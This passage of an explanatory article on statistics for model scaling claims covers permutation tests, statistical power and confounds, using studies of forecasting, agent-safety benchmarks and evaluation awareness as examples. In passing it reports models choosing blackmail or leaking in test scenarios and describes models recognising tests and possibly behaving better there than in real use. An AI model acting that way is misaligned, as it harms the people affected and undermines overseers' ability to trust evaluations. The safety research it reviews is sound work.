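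**Using only OpenAI's models** removes comparisons between developers. The correlation of −0.80 would be unlikely if capability and forecasting were unrelated (p = 0.008), and the correlation among Anthropic's five models was also negative. Merrill and colleagues argue that post-training is roughly constant within a developer, which seems a generous assumption for models ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.1. The three OpenAI models with the lowest ECI scores are also the only ones in the panel that can't reason before answering, so this comparison still doesn't separate capability from reasoning.

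Separating models by reasoning mode addresses that problem across the whole panel. The correlation was −0.56 among the 11 models that reasoned by default and −0.79 among the six that could reason but had it turned off. Neither figure is quite significant on its own, but mixing the two modes can't explain a negative correlation within each group. For the plain number series, the researchers had set reasoning to its lowest level where they could. When they raised it for three of the most capable models on a sample of the measles data, the correlation changed by less than 0.03.

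### Two sizes of Llama, with and without post-training

All of these checks select or adjust existing models. Merrill and colleagues also made a more direct comparison using Llama 3.1, an open-weight family from Meta. They tested the 70-billion- and 405-billion-parameter models, each in a base and a post-trained version. All four continued the same 100 simulated epidemics and 100 straight-line series, ten times each. The table gives the median CRPS at the longest horizon, 210 steps ahead.

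| Model | Epidemics, base | Epidemics, post-trained | Straight line, base | Straight line, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters | 190 | 230 | 5.3 | 6.4 |
| 405 billion parameters | 680 | 23,000 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

On the epidemic series, the larger base model did worse than the smaller one, and post-training made both worse. Post-training hardly changed the smaller model's error on the typical series, but it multiplied the error by at least ten on 41% of the series. For the larger model, the error grew at least tenfold on 63% of the series. On the straight-line series, neither size nor post-training made much difference.

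Developer and reasoning mode can't explain these differences, since all four models come from one family and none reasons before answering. But the result makes the original correlation harder to interpret. If post-training alone can make these forecasts worse, and models with higher ECI scores have had more of it, post-training may account for part of the apparent effect of capability across developers. The experiment doesn't show which part of post-training is responsible, because Meta combined several steps and didn't release the versions in between. It also collected forecasts differently, because base models don't reliably follow instructions to provide five values.

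### What the checks leave open

None of the checks deals separately with release date. Merrill and colleagues list it among the things that vary with the ECI, but removing developer averages doesn't remove its effect, and OpenAI's more capable models are mostly its newer ones. A better test would compare models of different capability released on the same date. GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, with ECI scores of 150, 146 and 141, would be suitable, but three models from one developer are too few to show much. The Llama comparison uses models from the same release, but it directly varies size and post-training rather than ECI.

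The study also relies on one index and leaves other capability rankings to future work. Of the 29 models, 23 have scores between 137 and 155, and five share a score of 147, so the order is uncertain in the most crowded part of the list. Another index could shift all of a developer's models in the ranking, as happens when the ECI counts only software engineering benchmarks. If an index scores all of one developer's models four points too high, subtracting the developer's average removes the error. This doesn't work if the index scores only that developer's newer models too high.

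The models' forecasts also depended on how the prompt described the series. When the prompt named the country and start date, the COVID-19 correlation went from −0.49 to +0.39. Adding one sentence that identified the numbers as data on a communicable disease weakened the measles correlation at 20 weeks from −0.50 to −0.08. Naming the country made no difference for hyperinflation. People who ask for a forecast usually say what they want to forecast, so the negative correlation may be weaker in ordinary use than in most of the study's tests.

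The researchers calculated the intervals by repeatedly drawing new panels from the same models while keeping the questions fixed. The intervals therefore show how much the result depends on the choice of models, but not how much it depends on which games they happened to generate. Lee and colleagues list 11 game worlds for the benchmark, and a few unusual wars could affect every model's score at once. The simulated epidemics make it less likely that such wars explain the whole pattern.

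The evidence is good that models with higher ECI scores in this panel made larger errors on this kind of series, and that differences between developers don't explain it. The evidence that capability itself caused the errors is weaker. The highest ECI score in the panel is 155, well below the 166 that GPT-6 Astra reached in September, so the pattern may or may not hold for current models.

### Comparing models within one family

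Studying a single model family avoids most disputes about developers, because its models usually share a training pipeline. But the models still differ in other ways, including size, number of layers and often training data.

*The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) compares language models' effective depth with their benchmark scores. Effective depth estimates how many clearly different internal states a model passes through as its stack of layers processes text. The paper divides this estimate by the number of layers. In five Qwen3.5 models, from 0.8 billion to 27 billion parameters, the resulting ratio correlated negatively with scores on the knowledge benchmark MMLU (−0.896) and the science benchmark ARC-Challenge (−0.913).

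These are ordinary correlations rather than rank correlations, but they are about as strong as correlations between models get. Gahtan and colleagues still decline to treat effective depth as a measure of capability, because the more capable Qwen models are also larger and deeper. Effective depth itself rises slightly with size, from between 1.08 and 1.15 for the models with 24 or 32 layers to 1.34 for the one with 64, so the negative correlation comes from dividing by the number of layers. Dividing almost any quantity that changes little between models by their number of layers would have given a similar result.

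Adding other families didn't settle the question. Across all 16 models, the correlation with HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, was −0.72. Without Pythia, a family of older and weaker models, it weakened to −0.43 and was no longer significant. The correlation with MMLU became slightly stronger when Pythia was left out. Differences between old and new families can therefore produce most of one correlation and slightly weaken another.

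A result from one model family may also fail to hold for another. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale* (2026) compares simple disagreement with an emotional appeal as ways of pressing a model to abandon an answer. In the main tests, simple disagreement had more effect than the emotional appeal on both Qwen models, but less on the eight-billion-parameter Llama. Studying either family alone would have given a clear but misleading answer about language models in general. In Parikh's study of tag questions, DeepSeek also differed from the other five families.

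The best compromise is to calculate the relationship within each of several families and then combine the results, as Parikh did for release order. This avoids ranking one developer's models against another's, and it shows whether the results agree across families. It works best when the families differ in what changes alongside capability. If honesty rises with capability among models of different sizes released on the same day, and also among successive models of the same size, then neither size nor date can explain both results. Developers may still give their larger models more careful post-training, and only a comparison like the one with Llama can separate out that effect.

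In the invented honesty study, this approach avoids the choice between mathematics and programming, since both tests give the same order within each developer. Honesty rises by 19 points from Alder Small to Alder Large and by 23 from Birch Old to Birch New. Alder's models differ in size and came out together, while Birch's differ in age, so the two comparisons don't share an obvious confounder. Cedar is excluded because it has only one model. The researcher can write that the more capable model was more honest at both developers with two models to compare. This is a smaller claim than her original one, but it no longer depends on how she ranks one developer against another.

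## How many models a scaling claim needs

The honesty researcher's narrower claim rests on two comparisons, one at Alder and one at Birch. If capability had nothing to do with honesty, the more capable model would still be the more honest one in both comparisons a quarter of the time. A longer test wouldn't fix this, because putting ten thousand questions to four models measures each model very precisely but still gives only four points on a graph of honesty against capability.

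Luck in the choice of questions scatters the points around any trend, and this scatter shrinks as the test gets longer. Models of equal capability also really do differ in honesty, for example because of their training, and no number of questions removes those differences. If σ_M is the standard deviation of these real differences and σ_Q is the standard deviation of a single answer, a model's score on n questions varies around the trend with a variance of

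σ_M² + σ_Q²/n

Suppose σ_M is 10 percentage points and σ_Q is 40, the value for a model that passes 80% of the questions. The typical distance from the trend is then 10.8 points with 100 questions and 10.0 points with 10,000.

A spreadsheet with 10,000 answers from each of four models has 40,000 rows. Unless the analyst specifies which rows belong to the same model, statistical software will treat them as 40,000 separate pieces of evidence. It may then report a tiny margin of error for a relationship based on four models. In the forecasting study by Merrill and colleagues, 28 models each answered about 330 questions at the longest horizon of the strategy game, giving about 9,240 forecasts. The correlation with capability still has 28 points, and the researchers calculated its uncertainty from those points.

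### Shuffling the results

An exact permutation test shows how often luck alone would produce a correlation at least as strong as the one observed. The analyst keeps the models in their capability order, assigns the outcome results to them in every possible order, and calculates the correlation each time. With N models, there are N! orders, which is N × (N − 1) × … × 1. The p-value is the share of these orders whose correlation is at least as far from zero as the observed one. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if p is below 0.05.

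Three models can be ranked in six orders, with correlations of 1, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and −1. In a two-sided test, both the perfect order and its reverse count, so even if the outcome always rises with capability, p is 2/6, or 0.33. For N models without ties, the lowest possible p is 2/N!, which is 0.083 for four models and 0.017 for five. A two-sided test on three or four models therefore can't give a significant result at the 0.05 level. A researcher who predicted the direction in advance can count only that side, which halves these figures.

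In the honesty study, the correlation of 0.9 with mathematics has a two-sided p-value of 10/120, or 0.083. With five models, only a perfect rank correlation gives a p-value below 0.05.

Across the five Anthropic models in the forecasting study, ECI score and forecasting accuracy had a correlation of −0.82, with an exact p of 0.13. Merrill and colleagues call this p-value "the natural floor" for five models, but their own formula gives a floor of 2/120, or about 0.017. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 both have an ECI of 143, so exchanging their forecasting results leaves the correlation unchanged. Because of this tie, two of the 120 possible orders give the lowest possible correlation, −0.97, and two give the highest, which raises the floor to 4/120, or 0.033.

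Of the 120 possible orders, eight give a correlation of −0.82 or lower and eight give +0.82 or higher, so the p-value of 0.13 is correct. It is four times the lowest p-value possible with these five models, so the result could have been significant but wasn't. This is only weak evidence against the pattern, because almost the same correlation was significant with OpenAI's ten models.

### Standard error and power

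The standard deviation of the correlation across all the shuffled orders is 1/√(N − 1). This is the standard error when capability and the outcome are unrelated, and so the typical size of a correlation that arises by chance. For five models it is 0.5.

A test also needs enough power, which is the probability of a significant result when the relationship is real. For a true correlation ρ, the number of models that gives 80% power is approximately

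N = 3 + ((1.96 + 0.84)/z)², where z = ½ ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ))

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance threshold and the 0.84 from 80% power. For a correlation of 0.5, z is 0.549 and N is 29. Rank correlations need slightly more data, so about 30 models is a reasonable target. The table gives figures for other panel sizes. Its last column is approximate, especially for the smallest panels.

| Models | Lowest possible p | Standard error if unrelated | Smallest significant correlation | Smallest true correlation detected with 80% power |
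|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.71 | none | none |
| 4 | 0.083 | 0.58 | none | none |
| 5 | 0.017 | 0.50 | 1.00 | almost 1 |
| 7 | 0.0004 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| 10 | below 0.0001 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| 18 | below 0.0001 | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| 30 | below 0.0001 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| 85 | below 0.0001 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

Small panels also exaggerate the relationships they detect. If the true correlation is 0.5 and a study has seven models, the result is significant only when the observed correlation reaches 0.79, so any significant positive finding will be at least 57% too large.

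Perlitz and colleagues advise using at least ten models, with a range of performance levels, to estimate how well two benchmarks agree. According to Dementaviciute and colleagues, the reason is that correlations from smaller sets vary substantially with the choice of models. Ten models are enough if the benchmarks agree strongly, but too few to support a claim about a moderate capability effect. Dementaviciute and colleagues compared persuasion tests using fifteen models, which gives a correlation a standard error of about 0.27. That is enough, as they say, to tell strong agreement from little or none.

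### A trade-off that disappeared

*Safety, or Just Capability?*, a July 2026 audit of agent-safety benchmarks, reports several correlations that changed as the number of models grew. Its researchers ran four safety benchmarks on up to 22 models from nine developers. R-Judge tests whether a model can tell if records of an agent's actions are safe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent obeys instructions an attacker has planted in its data, and AgentHarm tests whether it carries out harmful tasks. The researchers also tested the models on the knowledge benchmarks MMLU and GPQA.

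With seven models, there seemed to be a trade-off. Models better at recognising harmless records in R-Judge were less safe on AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. Among random sets of seven drawn from the 18, a quarter had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

That is about what chance would produce. If two rankings of seven models are unrelated, 27% of the possible orders give a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. The exact p-value for −0.64 is 0.14, so a permutation test would have shown from the start that the evidence for the trade-off was weak.

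Another of the audit's early results would have passed a permutation test but did not hold up when more models were added. Across the first nine models, scores for recognising harmless records had a correlation of 0.85 with MMLU scores, which gives a p-value below 0.01 if there are no ties. With 20 models, the correlation was only 0.16. A permutation test measures how often randomly reassigning the scores among the same nine models would produce a correlation at least as strong. It doesn't show whether those nine are typical of other models, and it doesn't adjust for the other correlations that the researchers looked at.

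These changes arose because there were too few models, not too few questions. The researchers split the questions of each longer benchmark in half at random and compared the models' scores on the two halves. After correction for the halves' shorter length, the correlations were all at least 0.96, which shows that the scores were precise.

The larger panel doesn't rule out a trade-off, because a rough 95% interval for a correlation of 0.02 with 18 models runs from −0.45 to 0.48. Leaving out one developer at a time gave correlations from −0.22 to +0.39. The benchmarks test different behaviour, so they can disagree without any of them being faulty. AgentHarm also counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so an incompetent model can look safe.

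The audit's other null results need the same caution. After adjusting for the knowledge scores, the researchers found no significant relationship between R-Judge, InjecAgent or AgentHarm and success on a test of multi-step retail tasks. With 18 models, they had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.62, but only about a 35% chance of detecting one of 0.4. The interval for AgentHarm ran from −0.79 to +0.23, so a strong negative relationship remains possible. MMLU and GPQA don't measure tool use or planning, so adjusting for them may also have missed much of what makes an agent capable.

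Each model took each benchmark once, so the audit can't show how much the results would vary between runs. Some results are missing because models couldn't complete the tests. AgentHarm, which requires tool use, has results for 19 models, while AgentDojo has results for only five, too few to support any conclusion about how it relates to the other benchmarks.

The researchers extended the panel in stages and planned each stage after seeing the results of the one before, which gave them several chances to stop at a convenient point. Before collecting results for the last stage, they wrote down its rules, including which 17 further models to try and what would count against their prediction. They correctly predicted that the correlation between knowledge scores and avoiding blackmail or leaks, which had been −0.44, would be between −0.20 and +0.25 in the full panel, but wrongly predicted that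 the interval around the new correlation would exclude −0.44. Nobody outside the team can confirm when they wrote these notes, and they describe all their analyses as exploratory.

### Near-duplicates and the effective number

The permutation test treats every order of the results as equally likely, which is wrong when some entries are near-duplicates. Suppose a researcher tests three models at low and high reasoning effort and enters each setting as a separate model. If all six entries fall in perfect order, the p-value is 2/720, or 0.003. The three models alone would give 0.33, and the extra entries add little evidence about other models.

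The effective number of models is the number of unrelated models that would give the same precision. For groups of m similar models each, it is roughly

N / (1 + (m − 1) r_C r_O)

Here r_C and r_O are the correlations between members of the same group in capability and in the outcome. Twelve models in four groups of three, with both correlations at 0.9, count as about 4.6 unrelated models. If the members of a group are alike in capability but their outcomes are uncorrelated, r_O is zero and the models count as twelve. Two sizes of one release may therefore count as nearly two models in one study and little more than one in another.

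The 28 models in the forecasting study come from seven developers and belong to 16 lineages. On the strategy game, Merrill and colleagues found a correlation of −0.42 (p = 0.025) across all 28 models. With only the most capable model from each developer, the correlation was −0.54, but p rose to 0.22. The result can also depend on which model represents each lineage. On the measles data, the correlation was −0.53 (p = 0.034) with the most capable model from each of the 16 lineages and −0.32 (p = 0.23) with the least capable.

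Another way to allow for similar models is to resample whole developers, so that all of a developer's models enter or leave the panel together. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, AgentHarm scores correlated at 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks across 19 models, after adjusting for knowledge scores. A permutation test on individual models gave p = 0.0005, and an interval for 19 unrelated models would run from about 0.4 to 0.9. Resampling the eight developers gave an interval from 0.17 to 0.97. Two models had no AgentHarm score, and if both had been very safe, that interval would have included zero.

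Few models remain when the comparison is limited to one developer. The same audit reports these correlations between knowledge scores and avoiding blackmail or leaks, for developers with at least four models.

| Developer | Models | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5 | +0.71 |
| OpenAI | 8 | +0.59 |
| Meta | 4 | −0.40 |
| Google | 4 | −0.60 |
| Qwen | 5 | −0.90 |
| Mistral | 4 | −1.00 |

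Studying only Anthropic's models would lead to the opposite conclusion from studying only Mistral's, but none of the six correlations is statistically significant. Even Mistral's perfect correlation has a p-value of 0.083. The average correlation, weighted by the number of models, is −0.14. If capability were unrelated to the outcome within each developer, that average would have a standard error of about 0.2, so it is consistent with no relationship. The average is more informative than any single developer's correlation because it uses 30 models instead of four or five, but the true relationship may differ between developers.

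### Curves through a few points

A scaling law is a stronger claim than a correlation because it gives the shape of the relationship as well as its direction. The usual candidate is a power law, y = aSᵇ, in which each tenfold increase in size S multiplies the outcome y by the same factor. It appears as a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. Any two points fit both a power law and an ordinary straight line exactly, so results from two models can't show which shape is right.

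Scores from more models help show which curve fits best only if the candidate curves differ by more than the noise in the scores. In an invented example, four models take a 200-question test, and a researcher fits a power law, a straight line and a single step to their scores.

| Size (billions of parameters) | Score | Power law | Straight line | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60 | 60.1 | 61.9 | 62 |
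| 14 | 64 | 63.9 | 63.4 | 62 |
| 32 | 70 | 69.9 | 67.7 | 73 |
| 70 | 76 | 76.1 | 76.9 | 73 |
| 400 (predicted) | not tested | 92 | 157 | 73 |

The scores have standard errors of just over three points, and no curve misses any score by more than three points. The power law looks best, but the data can't rule out the others. For a model with 400 billion parameters, the three curves predict 92%, 157% and 73%. A score of 157% is impossible, so the straight line must fail before that size, but this doesn't make the power law right, because it also passes 100%, at about 860 billion parameters.

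### Does evaluation awareness scale?

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. A model with this ability may behave better in tests than in real use, so safety researchers want to know whether larger models have more of it. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) studied 15 models from four families, with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters. The models included five sizes of Gemma 3 but only two of Llama 3.1. Many different curves pass through two points, so the Llama results can't establish the shape of the trend in that family.

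The researchers excluded Alibaba's Qwen models and put their results in an appendix. They cited unusual awareness patterns, which they linked to earlier reports of benchmark contamination. Their reason may be sound, but if researchers remove a family because of its unusual results, any law they find applies only to the families that remain.

*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) examined an earlier Qwen series and the older Gemma 2. It used probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity, to distinguish test prompts from prompts in real use. It scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen test prompt higher than a randomly chosen prompt from real use. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

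| Qwen 2.5 size (billions) | AUROC | Gemma 2 size (billions) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.711 | 2 | 0.756 |
| 3 | 0.792 | 9 | 0.660 |
| 7 | 0.690 | 27 | 0.586 |
| 14 | 0.754 | | |
| 32 | 0.730 | | |

A steady fall across three models has a p-value of 0.33, so the Gemma figures don't establish that awareness declines with size. But if the drop of 0.17 is larger than the measurement error, they count against a law in which awareness rises smoothly with size in every family. The Qwen figures both rise and fall, which a power law can't do.

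The broadest of these studies, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026), tested 37 open-weight models from seven families. The models read 500 conversations and judged which ones came from tests. Twenty-four did better than chance. The best, Qwen3-14B, had an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people.

AUROC rose by only about 0.07 for each tenfold increase in parameters, or about 0.13 from the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) to the largest (32 billion). Instruction tuning, a part of post-training, made a difference of up to 0.17 between two models of the same size. If the larger models in a panel were more often instruction-tuned, size would therefore seem to have a stronger effect than it does.

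These results don't directly refute the claim from 2025, because the studies may have measured different things. Nayan and colleagues found a correlation of only −0.11 between a model's judgements of the conversations and what a probe could detect in its internal activity, so one could grow predictably with model size while the other doesn't. Part of the weak trend may also come from models recognising the format of a prompt. On a test that separated format from purpose, the best AUROC was 0.622, and two models that had done fairly well on the conversations scored close to chance.

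### Seventy-five configurations and two good curves

A large panel can rule out some curves and still leave others. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 configurations with between 0.27 billion and 1,000 billion parameters. Each judged at least 5,000 dilemmas in which a self-driving car must harm one group or another. For nine factors, such as age and the number of people, Takemoto calculated how much the factor changed the model's choices. The distance D between these nine numbers and the corresponding human ones was

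D = √Σ(aᵢ − hᵢ)²

where aᵢ is the model's value for a factor and hᵢ is the human value. Larger models were closer to people, with a rank correlation of −0.73 between size and distance. Takemoto fitted four curves and compared their R², the share of the variation that a curve accounts for.

| Curve | Relationship | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | log D falls steadily with log S | 0.50 |
| Logarithmic | D falls steadily with log S | 0.47 |
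| Exponential | log D falls steadily with S | 0.19 |
| Linear | D falls steadily with S | 0.16 |

The exponential and linear curves clearly fit worse, which might not have been visible in a panel covering a narrow range of sizes. The choice between the power law and the logarithmic curve is much less clear, because their R² values differ by only 0.03 and aren't strictly comparable. One is the share of variation explained in log D, and the other is the share explained in D. A fairer comparison would convert both curves' predictions to distances and test them on models left out of the fit.

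Within the range of the data, the power law and the logarithmic curve give similar predictions. The power law predicts that a tenfold increase in size reduces the distance by about 21%. Far beyond the data, the curves must diverge, because the logarithmic curve eventually predicts a negative distance, which is impossible, while the power law never reaches zero.

Takemoto also allowed each model family f to have its own starting level and its own slope:

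log D = (a + u_f) + (b + v_f) log S + other terms

The average slope is b, and v_f is how far a family's slope departs from it. The other terms cover release date, extended reasoning and how the effect of reasoning changes with size. The estimate of b was −0.12, with a standard error of 0.016, and the standard deviation of slopes between families was only 0.017. The trend therefore doesn't come just from differences between families. Release date added nothing, but 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, so the study could hardly have detected a slow change over time.

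The effective number of models is lower than 75 because the panel includes DeepSeek V3, V3.1 and V3.2 and counts some models twice, with and without extended reasoning. The models fall into only five family groups, one of which is "Other". The sizes of the GPT and Claude models are also estimates. The evidence for a downward trend is good, but the small standard error understates the uncertainty in the exponent.

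### Claims that a small panel can support

Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues (2026), in *Language Equality has a Price*, had nine models play dialogue games in 30 languages. For five of the models, they used Kendall's tau to compare the ranking in English with four other rankings. Tau was 0.60 for Arena's human votes, 0.40 for GPQA Diamond, 0.20 for Humanity's Last Exam and zero for BrowseComp, a test of agents. They rightly call these figures "descriptive rather than significant", since with five models even a tau of 0.60 has an exact p-value of 0.23.

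Hakimov and colleagues also say that the order of the four tau values is what they would expect if the games measure something that existing benchmarks miss, but the order is weak evidence for this. Five models make ten pairs, so a difference of 0.20 in tau means that one more pair is in the opposite order. Three of the five models scored between 64.8 and 68.2 in English, from a single run. If two adjacent models among these three changed places, every tau would move by 0.20. Hakimov and colleagues have better evidence for tracing much of the disagreement to Nemotron-3-Ultra, which ranked third of the five in the games but 91st on Arena.

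The honesty researcher could similarly write that, among these five models, those with higher mathematics scores were mostly more honest (ρ = 0.9, exact p = 0.08). She could also print all five results so that readers can see which models account for the pattern.

A small panel of models can also provide a counterexample. In the dialogue games, the 675-billion-parameter Mistral-Large-3 averaged 40.5 points, while the far smaller Gemma-4-26B averaged 50.3. This disproves the claim that a larger model always plays better, but it is weak evidence about how often size helps.

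One model is enough to show that an ability exists, as in Lindsey's finding that a Claude model can sometimes name an injected thought. A second model is necessary only for the further claim that introspection improves with capability.

Showing a large difference between named models doesn't require a large panel either. In every official EU language, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored higher than all seven open-weight models that Hakimov and colleagues tested. The gap between the weaker commercial model and the best open-weight one ranged from 5.6 points in Greek to 35.8 in Irish. This is good evidence about those nine models, but a general claim about commercial models would rest on only two examples.

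In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Mistral-Large chose blackmail or leaking in 85% of 100 decisions, and o3-mini did so in 1%. If the decisions are independent, the 84-point gap has a standard error of less than four points. Testing more scenarios, rather than more models, would make this comparison more reliable, because the decisions were all variations on two stories, one about blackmail and one about a leak.
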